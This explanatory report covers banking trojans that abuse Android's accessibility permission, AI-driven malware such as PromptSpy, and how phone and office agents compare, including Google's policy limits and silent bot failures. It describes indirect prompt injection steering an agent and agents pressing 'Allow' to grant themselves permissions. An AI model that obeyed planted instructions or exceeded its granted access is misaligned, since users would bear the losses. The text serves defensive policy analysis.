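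The 13.9 is perhaps the most informative of these figures. It suggests that although the permission gave criminals access to everything at once, using it took separate work for each target. They, or people they bought code from, studied each bank's screens, wrote routines to match, and presumably had to repair them whenever the bank changed its app.

DVa also found that trojans used the permission to protect their own access. A suspicious owner has to go through the phone's settings to withdraw the permission or remove the app, and the malware can operate those screens too. Xu and colleagues counted six ways malware used accessibility to stay on the phone. The most common, preventing the owner from revoking permissions, appeared in 92% of the malware.

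The 3,579 samples that attacked banking apps came from only 55 families, an average of 65 per family, so many were probably slight variations on the same program. DVa tied 4,291 samples, or 44% of the total, to a specific target. The others may have targeted apps outside the 37,000, or may have lost contact with the servers that held their attack code. They may also have recorded everything the owner typed in any app, which DVa does not count. Each sample is a file, so the sample count doesn't measure how many phones were infected. Hong Kong's banks reported just over 30 cases of malware manipulating their apps in 2023.

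Xu and colleagues also began every test with the permission already granted, on the reasonable ground that criminals do talk people into granting it. Their results therefore describe what happens after an owner makes this mistake, but don't measure how often owners make it.

Criminals have continued these attacks since. *Android Bankers* (2026), published in April by the mobile security company Zimperium, describes four banking trojan campaigns that together targeted more than 800 banking, cryptocurrency and social media apps. This total can't be compared with DVa's to measure growth since 2022, because DVa counted an app only when it found accessibility routines written for it.

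### Coyote and the Windows counterpart

Windows also has an accessibility framework, called UI Automation. In July 2025 the internet security company Akamai reported, in *Coyote in the Wild*, the first malware it knew of that used this framework in real attacks. Coyote is a banking trojan aimed at people in Brazil, and other researchers had been following it since early 2024. The newer version used UI Automation to find the address of the website open in the victim's browser, and compared it with a list of 75 banks and cryptocurrency exchanges.

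Coyote made modest use of the framework. It read the screen to recognise its target, whereas the Android trojans also press buttons. Akamai, which had warned in December 2024 that criminals could misuse UI Automation, pointed out that malware could do more with it, such as reading data from other programs and manipulating their controls. Jang and colleagues had included Windows in their study eleven years earlier. Windows malware probably took so long to use the accessibility route because it had little need of it, since desktop programs have plenty of other ways to spy on each other.

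Coyote matters for agents mainly because Windows did not require its victims to change a setting before it could read other programs. An Android trojan has to get its victim to make such a change, and many attacks presumably fail at that step. On Windows, installing a desktop agent is enough to let it read other programs, whether or not its maker chooses to ask for access to each app.

### Language models in the malware of 2026

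Like any other screen automation, a malware script that works on one phone may press the wrong item on another, because phone makers rearrange Android's menus, translate them into dozens of languages and change them with each version.

In February 2026, the security company ESET discovered a trojan that it named PromptSpy and called the first known Android malware to use generative AI to operate the interface. PromptSpy's main purpose is the conventional one of giving a criminal remote control of the phone once the victim has enabled accessibility. It uses Google's Gemini only to keep the malicious app pinned in the list of recent apps, so that neither the owner nor the system closes it. According to ESET, this is difficult for a fixed script because the way to pin an app differs between manufacturers. PromptSpy instead sends Gemini a text description of the screen, carries out the action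 Gemini returns, and sends the new screen, repeating the process until Gemini confirms that the app is locked.

The malware runs the same loop as a screen-driven agent, using the accessibility tree to read the screen. Its request to the model also looks innocent. People pin apps all the time, so a model could not tell from the request that it was helping a thief. Whether the action was harmful depended on who had asked for it and why, and neither was on the screen.

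ESET had received no reports of PromptSpy from its customers' devices and thought it might be only a proof of concept. But the samples had come from a website, already offline, that seemed to be part of a campaign against people in Argentina, so ESET did not rule out that somebody had used it. PromptSpy also relied on a commercial model, through an access key that the criminals' server supplied. The model's provider can cancel the key, although the criminals can presumably send another.

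A second case followed in September, when Zimperium reported on a trojan called RatHat. Arntz (2026) writes in *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs*, a summary for the security company Malwarebytes, that RatHat gives a live AI assistant access to the accessibility tree and lets it decide where to tap or scroll. This goes further than pinning an app. RatHat also puts fake login screens over financial apps, intercepts text messages and can work out a PIN from where the owner's finger touches the screen.

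Only ESET says that attackers turned to AI because their scripts kept breaking. Arntz mentions a different advantage, that a trojan which takes a different path each time is harder for security software to recognise by rules or signatures. His article describes what RatHat can do, but doesn't give the number of infected phones or the amount of money stolen.

Malware can also navigate a phone's settings without a language model. ESET's *Silent takeover* (2026), published on 1 December, describes TZRat, which the company had found on devices in Romania and the United Arab Emirates. TZRat poses as the Chrome browser and navigates Android's settings using a built-in list of phrases in 38 languages. For some tasks, such as handling permission dialogs and preventing its own removal, it recognises more than 80 language variations. A language model that can read any menu makes most of the work of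 collecting these phrases unnecessary, and makers of commercial agents promise their customers roughly the same benefit.

TZRat and RatHat also each used the accessibility permission to switch on a legitimate tool that app developers use for testing. Each gained privileges this way that the permission does not cover and that an ordinary app cannot request. TZRat's privileges let the criminals watch the screen live without the consent box or icon that Android normally shows.

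ESET does not know how TZRat reached its victims, and Antoniuk (2026), in *Suspected Chinese-speaking hackers spy on Android phones in Romania, UAE*, pointed out that the company did not report how many devices were infected. The evidence for AI in this kind of malware consists of two families, one of which may never have been used to steal from anyone. All the losses that anyone has put a figure on came from older methods. This is unlikely to last, because the models that malware authors can rent are quickly getting better at navigating a screen.

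### How far the comparison with agents holds

An AI agent with the accessibility permission has the power that FluBot had. It can read and act in the apps on the phone and answer Android's requests for further permissions, and it looks like the customer to a bank or shop. Some agents have less power. One that runs in a browser reaches only what the browser reaches, and Google is building a separate framework for Gemini. But even a browser agent carries the user's identity from one site to the next, so the comparison with FluBot still applies on a smaller scale.

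Unlike the trojans, agents and screen readers are not made to steal. But the good record of screen readers is only partly reassuring about agents. If a web page contains a hostile instruction, a screen reader speaks it aloud and the user decides what to think of it, whereas an agent reads it and also chooses the next action. An outsider who tries indirect prompt injection does not need a fake drama app or a persuasive tutorial, since the user has already granted the agent access. The outsider would have less control than a trojan's operator, because the model may ignore the instruction or the harness may block the action. If the injection succeeds, though, the agent carries out the outsider's instruction with the user's permissions.

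Consent only partly distinguishes the malware from an agent. The victims in Taiwan consented in the sense that they turned the setting on themselves, for what they took to be a video app. The buyer of an agent, unlike them, knows what she is installing. But she is probably thinking of a particular task, and the permission covers the whole phone. If she wanted help with groceries and the agent can also read her messages from the bank, she probably never decided to allow that.

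Agents compare best with malware on accountability, because their makers can be identified. Europol could not name FluBot's operators when it announced the takedown, and ESET can say only that TZRat's operators probably speak Chinese. Amazon, however, could take Perplexity to court over its agent, and a company that learns of a fault in its agent can correct it for all users. This makes deliberate abuse less likely and repairs faster. Knowing an agent's maker does not settle who made a particular transfer, because the bank's records show the customer in either case.

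Because of these differences, some of what happened with malware gives little guidance about agents. The most obvious example is resistance to removal. PromptSpy puts invisible overlays on the buttons for uninstalling it, so the owner has to restart the phone in safe mode to remove it. An honest developer has no reason to design that. The targeting of banks also reflects the motives of the malware's developers. These numbers can't be used to estimate a failure rate for agents either. Every sample in DVa was malware, and the police in Taiwan counted only reported thefts, so neither source shows what share of apps with the accessibility permission does any harm.

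Other lessons apply to any software that has the permission, whatever its purpose. Android's permission boxes, like a shop's order review page, do not stop software that can press the button itself. Moving the check to a text message doesn't help if the agent can read the user's messages, as malware did to get one-time codes. A check meant to involve a person has to reach her by a route the agent cannot operate, such as a second device.

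A list of the permissions an agent currently holds may therefore also understate what it can do. The trojan in Taiwan started with one permission and gained a dozen more within about a minute. An agent that is only trying to finish its task might press "Allow" to get the box out of the way, as it would with a cookie notice. Its developer can forbid this, and anyone can test the rule by giving the agent a task that needs a permission it lacks and seeing whether it stops to ask.

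On-device fraud also shows that when an agent works on a customer's own phone, the bank can no longer treat a payment from that phone as a sign that the customer made it. An agent under an attacker's influence might make a payment that looks exactly like the customer's own.

AI agents share only some of malware's concealment. Trojans hide behind overlays, and in some of the Taiwanese cases they moved money while the owner was probably asleep. No reputable agent is designed to deceive its user in this way, but it may work in a background window or overnight for convenience, and it may act on text in the accessibility tree that never appears on the screen. The user then sees about as little as a trojan's victim does, even though nobody meant to hide anything.

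Android's many manufacturers, languages and redesigns gave users a protection that nobody planned. For years, criminals had to write and repair routines for one app or one phone at a time. DVa's 13.9 routines per target and TZRat's phrasebook both reflect this work. Software that can read an unfamiliar screen removes much of it. An agent can then help with an app its developer has never seen, and an attacker who takes control of that agent can use the same ability without writing anything specific to the victim's bank.

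## Can the accessibility permission be narrowed without harming those who need it?

A screen reader has to work in every app on the phone, so Google cannot simply narrow the accessibility permission for everyone. Since 2017 it has mostly tried to decide which apps should have the permission. The decision is easy for a screen reader and much harder for a password manager, an AI agent, or an automation app that some disabled people use.

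### The threat of 2017

In November 2017, Google wrote to developers whose apps used the accessibility API. It gave them 30 days to explain to users how their apps used the permission to help people with disabilities, and to stop using it for anything else or risk having their apps removed from the Play Store.

Many popular and harmless apps did not meet this requirement. SecurityWeek named the password manager LastPass and the automation app Tasker. Tasker's developer had not designed it for disabled people, although some disabled people used it. The blog post *Google’s Extremely Shortsighted and Bizarre New Restrictions on Accessibility Services* (2017) complained that Google hadn't defined "disabilities".

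Google had also put ordinary features into the accessibility API. In CommonsWare's *AccessibilityServices, Play Store Bans, and API Design*, an Android developer sympathised with the ban because approving legitimate apps is easier than rooting out every malicious one. But he pointed out that an app could detect a swipe across the phone's fingerprint sensor only through that API. An app therefore had to request the power to read the whole phone just to detect a gesture that isn't sensitive.

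In December, Google paused the 30-day notice while it evaluated "responsible and innovative" uses of the API, according to the email that Android Police (2017) published. The permission stayed as broad as before. But LastPass's reprieve came with details of Google's plans for autofill, a separate Android interface through which a password manager can fill in a login form without reading everything else. XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service* noted that by 2021 Google could recommend alternatives for many of the features that had depended on the accessibility API. Offering such alternatives is probably the least harmful way to narrow the permission, because password managers can do their job with less access while screen readers keep all of theirs.

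### Declarations, labels and restricted settings

Google's second attempt, in 2021, was milder. Developers of apps built for Android 12 or later had to declare their use of the API and get Google Play's approval. *Use of the AccessibilityService API* reserves the label "accessibility tool" for apps whose primary purpose is to support people with disabilities, such as screen readers and switch, voice or braille systems. Other apps can use the API, but they must show a separate notice explaining what data they read and why, and the user must actively agree. The developer also sends Google a video showing the app, including what happens when the user refuses.

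The declarations gave Google a record of who wanted the permission and for what, and a label it could use in later rules. They didn't reduce what an approved app could do with the permission. They also did nothing about sideloaded trojans, which people install from outside the store.

Android 13 dealt with some of those in 2022. If someone installs an app from a downloaded file, Android blocks the accessibility switch for that app until she opens the app's information page and allows "restricted settings". This hinders a hurried victim, but a patient criminal can talk her through the steps, much as the Taiwanese trojan used tutorial screens to get its permission. Android also exempted apps installed by the method app stores use, because many people get legitimate apps from stores other than Google's. Criminals soon wrote installers that used the same method. A blind person who downloads a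 screen reader from its maker's website has to find the extra setting without the screen reader she is trying to turn on.

Android 14 lets developers mark part of a screen as sensitive, so that only services labelled as accessibility tools can read it. A bank could hide an account balance from an automation app and still let the TalkBack screen reader speak it aloud. The protection depends on developers using it and on services being labelled accurately.

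### The 2026 rule against autonomous apps

None of these measures distinguished an AI agent from other software. Google drew that distinction in a change to its Play policy, announced in October 2025 and effective from 28 January 2026. Under the new wording, an app that "autonomously initiates, plans, and executes actions or decisions" cannot request the accessibility API. Google kept this rule unchanged in the version of the policy in force since July 2026.

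According to Google's help page, any automation must serve "a narrow and clearly understood purpose". An app may follow fixed "if this happens, do that" rules that a person has defined. A verified accessibility tool may act autonomously, but only to assist people with disabilities.

Google probably reads its rule as banning agents that pick each tap from a screenshot, because the rule contrasts the banned behaviour with scripts, and these agents don't follow one. The wording leaves some room for argument, though. Most screen-driven agents act only after a user asks for something, such as a grocery order, so someone could argue that they plan and execute but do not "initiate". It is harder to classify an app in which a language model writes the script and the user approves it before it runs. The steps are then fixed, but it is debatable whether a human has defined them.

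Google's *Preview* of the change says that autonomous behaviour can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, and use the interface deceptively by acting without the user's knowledge or consent. The policy already prohibited all apps, autonomous or not, from changing settings without permission, working around security controls or deceiving users. The new clause therefore adds a ban on agents that do none of these things.

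There are better reasons for treating a script differently from an agent. A reviewer can compare a script with its stated purpose, and a short video can show nearly everything it does. An agent decides what to do after the review, on screens that neither the reviewer nor the developer has seen. A script also can't mistake text on a web page for an instruction, so one that silences the phone at nine o'clock won't forward bank codes to a stranger because a message tells it to.

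These reasons apply when an honest developer's software goes wrong or someone else redirects it. They don't help against a dishonest developer. The Cerberus trojan could fill in and send a bank transfer with a fixed script, and being predictable didn't make it less harmful. The rule also doesn't change how much access an app has. An automation app that does one harmless thing holds the same permission as an agent, and could read the same messages from the bank if its developer altered it. Google's distinction is therefore a fairly good judgement about what a reviewer can check, but it does little to limit the damage an app could do.

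The exemption for accessibility tools has a different basis. Google allows agents in these tools because the benefit is larger. This is reasonable, but the user faces the same risk, since an agent in a tool for people with motor impairments can misread a page or follow a planted instruction as easily as any other agent. The user may also get less warning. Labelled tools don't have to show the separate notice and consent screen, because it is obvious why a screen reader reads the screen. But users may not realise that a tool which used to press buttons on command now chooses which buttons to press.

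### Who can still offer an agent

The rule affects Google's competitors more than Google, because Google is giving Gemini its own framework in Android, alongside AppFunctions. Rival assistants distributed through the Play Store cannot use the accessibility API instead.

*Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported in July that the European Commission had ordered Google, under the Digital Markets Act, to let people use other companies' assistants to perform actions in their apps. Google replied that giving outside apps such deep permissions risked a security catastrophe. Both sides have a commercial or political stake, but the risk Google describes is real, and it applies to Gemini too. If Google can make its own agent safe enough with confirmation steps and a live view, a regulator can fairly ask why a rival that accepted the same conditions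 would be more dangerous.

Restricting the permission to specialist apps limits which agents disabled people can use. Google says that a voice-activated assistant for the general public doesn't qualify as an accessibility tool, even if it would help people with motor impairments in some situations. A woman with a severe tremor, for example, might want an agent to do her weekly shopping. A specialist app could do this through the accessibility API, but the mainstream agent that her friends use on their laptops could not, although she would benefit from it more than they do. Specialist apps have fewer customers to pay for development, so she may wait longer for a good one or pay more for it.

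Google has reason to be strict, because if helping some disabled people were enough, nearly every agent would qualify and the label would mean nothing. But the public debate over where to draw the line has mostly been among Google, app developers and technology journalists. They have shown that disabled people could be harmed both by malware and by going without useful software, but not how disabled people themselves would weigh those harms. Organisations that represent them would be better placed to say.

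### Advanced Protection in Android 17

Apps must follow the Play rule to be listed in the store. Android 17 enforces a restriction on the phone itself when the user turns on Advanced Protection, a mode for people who expect serious attacks.

Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps that misuse accessibility* describes a pre-release test of the restriction. With Advanced Protection on, a Pixel 9a blocked dynamicSpot, an app that shows notifications in a floating bubble, from getting the accessibility permission. The phone also removes the permission from unlabelled apps that already have it. The tester could use dynamicSpot again only by turning off Advanced Protection altogether.

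The restriction went beyond the beta. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) presents it as part of Android 17, and in October The Hacker News' *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (2026) reported it as a feature of the system. On these phones, the distinction between fixed automation scripts and agents no longer matters because both lose the permission.

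This defends against trojans much better than anything Google had done before. The victim of a fake video app can't grant it the accessibility permission, however persuasive its tutorial is. A trojan might falsely label itself an accessibility tool, but Advanced Protection also blocks installation from unknown sources, according to The Hacker News, so the trojan would first have to get past a store's review.

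People have to turn on Advanced Protection themselves, and those who would fall for a fake drama app probably won't. Someone who relies on Tasker to manage a disability also has to choose between the app and the protection. Google plans to let organisations turn on Advanced Protection for the phones they manage, so an employer may make that choice for a disabled employee.

Google is also working on a method that doesn't depend on labels. Android's Live Threat Detection monitors how apps behave and warns the owner about suspicious patterns, such as an app using the accessibility permission to keep nearly invisible content on the screen. A legitimate screen reader doesn't need to do that, so the warnings should do little harm to people who rely on one. Google gives no figures for how many trojans the system catches or how often it raises false alarms.

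### Apps from outside the store

For most phones, the main gap is still sideloading. A criminal who sends people a link to an app file has no Play Store listing that Google could remove. The campaigns of autumn 2026 went on after the January rule took effect.

Google's next step is to make anonymous apps harder to install. *Expanding Android developer verification in 2027*, on the Android Developers' Blog, announces a wider rollout of a scheme in which developers confirm their identity to Google. People will still be able to install apps from unverified developers, but *Android's sideloading freedom is about to get a lot more complicated worldwide* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that they will have to go through extra steps and wait 24 hours.

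A day's delay should help most when a criminal is hurrying the victim, for instance by claiming on the phone that her savings are in danger. It will help less against an app that promises free television, because the victim can easily wait a day. Verifying developers' identities makes them easier to trace, although organised criminals may be able to borrow or buy an identity. Both measures reduce the number of malicious apps that get as far as requesting the permission, but neither narrows what it allows.

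### How macOS and Windows compare

Apple lets any Mac app request the accessibility permission, which allows it to control other apps, without checking whether it serves disabled people. The user must turn the permission on for each app in the system settings. Recording the screen requires a separate permission. A third, called Automation, covers commands from one particular app to another, so a user can let a program control her calendar but not her email. Only Automation limits which apps a program can reach, and it works only with apps that accept such commands. A screen-driven agent usually needs the accessibility permission, which covers every app. Anthropic adds a limit that macOS doesn't provide by having Claude ask a Mac user before opening each new app.

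Windows doesn't require ordinary desktop programs to have such a permission, as the Coyote case showed, but it has narrower, stricter protections. A program with ordinary rights can't send clicks to one running as administrator, and by default Windows shows the prompt for administrator rights on a separate screen that ordinary programs can't operate. Assistive software can get an exception to the first restriction if it has a valid digital signature and is installed in a protected folder.

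Android could borrow from both. If ordinary apps couldn't press the "Allow" button on a permission prompt, trojans couldn't use it to grant themselves more permissions. But people who operate their phones entirely through a switch or a head tracker need assistive software to press that button for them, so the prompt would have to accept input from a few trusted tools, and the phone would need a way to identify those tools.

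### The dispute over the Doubao phone

All these restrictions work only if an agent gets its power through the accessibility permission. In December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, launched an agent that doesn't, the Doubao phone assistant, which came built into ZTE's Nubia M153. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, explains that the assistant uses a system-level permission to read the screen and tap as if it were the user, which requires the phone manufacturer's cooperation. Google's store rules don't apply to it, and China blocks Google's services anyway.

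Within days, the phone's owners reported trouble. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) describes how WeChat, the messaging and payment app that almost everyone in China uses, logged people out with a warning about an abnormal login environment. The Agricultural Bank of China's app reportedly blocked the assistant too, and so did the shopping site Taobao and the payment app Alipay. WeChat's representative said the company had taken no specific action and the phone might have triggered existing security controls. This is plausible, since banks and payment apps had spent years learning to detect software that taps the screen. Sacks reports that banks could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's.

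That month ByteDance gave way on the most sensitive uses, restricting the assistant in financial apps, competitive games and apps that pay users for activity. China Daily (2025) reported that the company also called for protecting users' right to use AI. Some media said that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives, but a source told TechNode (2025) that this was untrue.

The consumer version followed in September 2026, with rules that ByteDance called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol. App developers could allow or refuse the assistant for a whole app, a page or a type of action. 罗 (2026), in *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名*, reported for the Beijing News that developers could, for example, forbid only screenshots or only simulated typing. For the first 30 days, the assistant would operate other companies' apps only if those companies had agreed. After that, it would gradually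 start operating apps that had not refused, based on a judgement of each app's risk.

That is a much finer division than Android's accessibility permission offers. The objection is that ByteDance enforces it and treats an app's silence as consent. *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), compared the arrangement to a neighbour who will walk in unless you lock the door. The assistant keeps its full power over every app, and an app that refuses is relying on ByteDance to honour the refusal. The commentary also notes that a Chinese industry standard for financial agents, which ByteDance's own cloud division helped to write, requires the opposite default, forbidding agents to read or operate a financial app's screens unless the institution has agreed.

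When the 30 days ended on 14 October, the companies behind much of China's internet had refused. The list grew to 155 apps during the day, according to 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026). Tencent, which owns WeChat, accounted for 66 of them and Alibaba for 23. A week later, according to its website, the assistant was limiting its own operations in banking, payment and lending apps. Industry insiders cited in 中国宁波网's *豆包手机助手：主动对银行、支付等金融类应用限制相关的操作能力* (2026) say banks worry that an agent recording the screen might capture a verification code, that a mistaken transfer is hard to reverse, and that there is no settled rule on whether the bank, the customer, the AI company or the phone maker pays for it.

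Security doesn't explain the whole list, which includes DeepSeek and Kimi, chatbots that compete with Doubao. 中国商报's *对豆包“说不” 互联网巨头争夺AI流量入口* (2026) points out that Tencent and Alibaba were refusing ByteDance's agent while connecting shops, taxis and restaurants to their own agents. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) notes that the published list doesn't include reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether a company refused the agent to protect its customers' money or its own traffic.

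The protocol, as reported, also makes no exception for users with disabilities. Owners can still operate the 155 apps by hand, which is a small inconvenience for most people. But for someone who bought the phone because she can't do that reliably, the 155 likely include the apps she most needs help with.

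## Why office bots fail without raising an alarm

An office bot's problems come from the screens it operates, and rarely from the disputes over access that surround phone agents, because it has its employer's permission to work. A supplier or an IT department can change those screens at any time, and people cope with most changes so easily that nobody thinks to warn the bot's owner. Some changes stop the bot. After others, it keeps running, does the wrong thing and reports success, so the firm may not find out for weeks.

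### Screens change without notice

Companies that publish a structured API normally give it a version number and warn developers before they change it. If a program sends a request that no longer fits, the server can return an error code. Screen interfaces don't have these safeguards. When a supplier renames a button, its customers can read the new label, but a bot only checks whether its selector matches something on the page, and the matching element may no longer do the same job.

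*Visual Web Test Repair* (Stocco, Yandrapally and Mesbah, 2018) shows that a small change can break a web test, a script that clicks and types its way through a website to check that it works. In a new version of one address book program, the developers had rebuilt the login button as a different type of page element. The button looked the same and stayed in the same place, but the test couldn't find it because it searched for the old type.

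The new version also had a different form for adding a contact, and the script found the form's text boxes by counting them. It would still have entered the first name and surname correctly, but it would have typed the company's name into the nickname box. Almost any text is a valid nickname, so the program would probably have accepted it.

### Finding nothing and finding the wrong thing

The missing login button causes a loud failure, because the script stops and somebody has to repair it. The nickname can cause a silent failure. Unless a later step fails, the script finishes normally and leaves a mistake in the address book.

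Bots can fail silently in other ways too. A bot may read a field before the page has finished loading and copy a blank. If a supplier adds a line to an invoice, the bot may copy the subtotal because it now appears where the total used to be. A bot may also repeat a payment that has already gone through, just as an agent may retry an API call after the reply is lost.

A small difference in timing can determine whether a script stops with an error or silently does the wrong thing. *Who's to Blame?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that enters two children's ages on the travel site Agoda. After the script chooses the first child's age, that menu can remain in the page for a moment. When the script then looks for "7 years old" for the second child, it may find that option in the first child's menu. Usually the old menu disappears before the click, and the script stops with an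 error. If the menu remained slightly longer, the click might change the first child's age instead. The popular automation tool Selenium makes such mix-ups more likely because it takes the first match when a selector fits several elements.

Stocco and colleagues examined 733 selectors that broke in tests of four open-source web applications across releases. Of these, 695 found nothing and 38 found the wrong element. In about a third of those 38 cases, the test continued past the mistake and stopped only at a later step. An office bot that did the same might save data before it stopped.

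They observed no silent failures, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because they compiled their list by running the tests on each new version and noting where the tests broke. By their own account, a silent failure shows up only if somebody inspects what the script did on the screen. Tests are also better able than bots to catch their own mistakes, since a test compares a result with the expected one. Many bots make no such check and go straight from the last click to the next record.

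### Error handling that hides the error

A bot that stops overnight leaves a backlog and an irritated manager, so its developer has good reason to write error handling that keeps it running. The bot might try a second selector when the first finds nothing, fill in a default value when it can't read a field, repeat a step that seems to have failed, or skip a difficult record.

Backup selectors, default values, retries and skipping records are all sensible in some situations, but each can hide a failure that would otherwise be noticed. If the button labelled "Save" has gone, a backup selector that clicks the third button in the row may now press "Save and send". A default of zero is harmless for an optional discount but harmful for an outstanding debt. Retrying a search is safe, but retrying a payment can send the money twice. A bot that skips 20 records out of 400 may still end its run with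 the message "completed", even though those 20 were never processed.

Automatic repair carries a similar risk. Taha, Papadakis and Muller (2026), in *Industrial Replication of COLOR*, analysed 4,471 test runs spread over 133 days in a company's development system. Broken selectors and elements that weren't visible were the main causes of instability. Their repair tool suggested a replacement for every broken selector it captured, and its first suggestion was usually correct. A tester who reviews the suggestions loses a few minutes to the incorrect ones, but a bot that applied them without review might click the wrong element and continue.

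### The cost of not noticing

Suppose a bot copies 400 customer records a day from one system to another. An update to the first system changes how it displays customers with two addresses, who make up 5% of the total, and the bot starts copying the old address for them. Nobody notices for 11 days. The damage is easy to estimate:

wrong records = records per day × share affected × days until noticed

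400 × 0.05 × 11 = 220

Over the same 11 days the bot copies 4,180 records correctly, which is partly why nobody notices the errors. Someone who opens one record at random has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the bot compared each record with the source and stopped at the first mismatch, it would probably stop within the first hour or two of the first day. It would leave one wrong record, or none if it compared them before saving.

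When the bot stops, 400 records a day wait until somebody repairs it, but the firm knows which records are waiting. After a silent failure, the firm has to find the 220 wrong records among 4,400, and by then it may have sent letters to some of the old addresses. The formula counts only the wrong records, not their consequences.

The number of days matters less when a bot works in large batches. A US government guide quoted in GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) warns that a single automation can process tens of thousands of transactions at a time. If a bot processed 20,000 records overnight and the same 5% were affected, it would make 1,000 mistakes before anyone arrived at work.

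### How quickly scripts break

The best measurement of how long such scripts last comes from a study that Zhang, Yao and colleagues presented at ASE 2025, a software engineering conference. They converted recordings of tasks that people had carried out on popular websites in 2023, such as booking travel or filling in a form for a quote, into tests, and chose the longest test for each of 120 sites. To make the tests more reliable, they ranked selectors from most to least stable and added a routine that waited for each element to be ready.

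The researchers ran the 120 tests in late 2024, about a year and a half after the recordings, and all of them failed. They repaired each test by hand until it passed at least twice. When they reran the tests about six months later, 98 (81.7%) failed.

| Main cause of the second failure | Tests |
|---|---|
| Incidental changes to the page | 50 |
| Poorly chosen selectors | 24 |
| Steps added, removed or changed | 12 |
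| Out-of-date test data | 5 |
| Other causes | 7 |

Incidental changes, which are side effects of unrelated work on the site, often altered identifiers that developers consider stable, including labels made specifically for automated tests. A carefully chosen selector therefore helps only until the site's developers change the identifier it uses, and they may not know that anyone depends on that identifier.

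If the tests broke at a steady rate, half would have been broken after about ten weeks. This estimate is rough because the researchers didn't run the tests in between. Earlier research that they cite gives test cases a longer typical half-life, of 5 to 12 months. The researchers chose the longest test on each site, which probably explains some of the difference, since a longer script has more places to break.

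Office bots use the same technique as these tests, but often on screens that change less. A mainframe terminal may look the same for years, and a firm's own IT department can warn the people who run the bots before it changes something. Bots that collect data from suppliers' portals or public websites lack these advantages. Bots also run every day, so people can repair each break as it happens instead of facing six months of changes at once. The 81.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how many bots fail, but better evidence that a script on a busy public website needs repeated repairs.

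The study also measured errors that made a test fail, which are mostly the obvious ones. It doesn't show whether the 22 tests that passed still did exactly what they had done six months earlier. The researchers then gave the 98 broken tests to OpenAI's o3 model, which repaired 81 of them. But they counted a repair as successful once the test got past the step where it had stopped, which can also happen when the test clicks the wrong element.

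### Staff who no longer do the work

The 11 days in the example depend on somebody recognising a wrong address. A clerk who used to copy the records herself might remember that a certain customer had moved. Two years after the bot took over, she may have left or may see only the bot's daily summary.

Researchers call this "process knowledge loss". Mirispelakotuwa, in *Unveiling Dynamics Between Robotic Process Automation and Process Knowledge Loss* (2025), divides the knowledge at risk into the order of the steps, the circumstances that affect them, and the practical experience of doing them. The experience probably matters most for silent failures. A written procedure can preserve the order of the steps, but it is unlikely to include the fact that one supplier's invoices never exceed a few hundred pounds.

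Mirispelakotuwa's review of earlier research found ten factors that affect the loss, including staff turnover, the division of tasks between people and bots, and automation complacency, the habit of trusting a system because it usually works. Some of that research found that staff struggle to trace errors and handle exceptions when a bot fails. *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, an interview study of companies that use bots for accounting, found that employees may come to rely on bots and forget how to do the tasks by hand, according to the American Accounting Association's summary. The study also found that companies often underestimate the cost of maintaining bots and use them to patch over faults in the underlying systems.

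This research is at an early stage. Mirispelakotuwa's doctoral project has so far drawn on seven interviews with RPA experts and a case study of a clothing manufacturer, and more case studies are under way. The project also found that organisations keep some of the knowledge after they automate. Neither project measured whether staff who had stopped doing a task missed more errors in it than staff who still did it. A firm could test this by planting a few wrong records and comparing how many each group catches. Until someone does that, the link to silent failure is a reasonable inference from what managers and employees say.

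### What US government auditors found

Companies seldom publish their bots' mistakes, but inspectors general audit US government departments and publish the results. Three of these audits show how well departments monitored their bots.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development reported that it had 14 bots in use, saving 13,644 hours of work a year. Its inspector general found seven in use, saving about 1,015 hours (HUD OIG, *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective*, 2023). The department's IT office didn't know that two bots had stopped working, or that staff were relying on another that ran in an environment meant only for testing.

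The department's bot software could keep central logs of what every bot did, but it wasn't storing them, and neither the officials nor the contractor who ran the system had realised. Without those logs, the IT office had no central record of error rates or failed runs. One bot also searched a database under a machine's identity rather than the identity of the employee using it, so the database's owner could not easily tell who had made a search.

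HUD OIG comes closest to documenting a silent failure in a footnote about one bot in use that reportedly produced inaccurate results. Its user said the office might go back to doing the work by hand. The footnote leaves out what was wrong, how many results were affected and how long the bot had been running before the user noticed.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages property and purchasing for the US government, had a much larger programme, with 119 active bots in December 2022. Its rules were good on paper. Managers had to set up automatic monitoring to alert them if a bot read or moved more data than it should. The employees in charge of each bot had to check its logs for processing errors every week, and the programme had to review every bot once a year.

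GSA OIG found that the programme never built the monitoring or completed the annual reviews, and that the employees who were supposed to read the logs had never had access to them. Managers called many of the security requirements unrealistic. In February 2023, during the audit, the agency published a new version of its rules that dropped all three requirements. GSA OIG's list of recommendations shows four of the seven as open, including the one on monitoring.

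GSA disputed part of the report, saying that its controls made it "technically impossible for a bot to erroneously delete thousands of records" before anyone noticed, because a bot could delete or overwrite data only if somebody had programmed it to. That limit is useful, but it wouldn't have prevented the error with the 220 addresses, because someone had programmed that bot to overwrite addresses and it replaced them with the wrong ones.

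The third audit concerns a bot at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The bot collects information from several outside websites to help officials decide whether a company is fit to receive a government contract. In *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) estimated that the bot had saved about $328,800 in its first year and urged the IRS to use it more. TIGTA says in a footnote that it did not check the bot's accuracy against the manual process. If one of the websites had moved a field, the bot might have collected the wrong information about companies and still saved the same number of hours.

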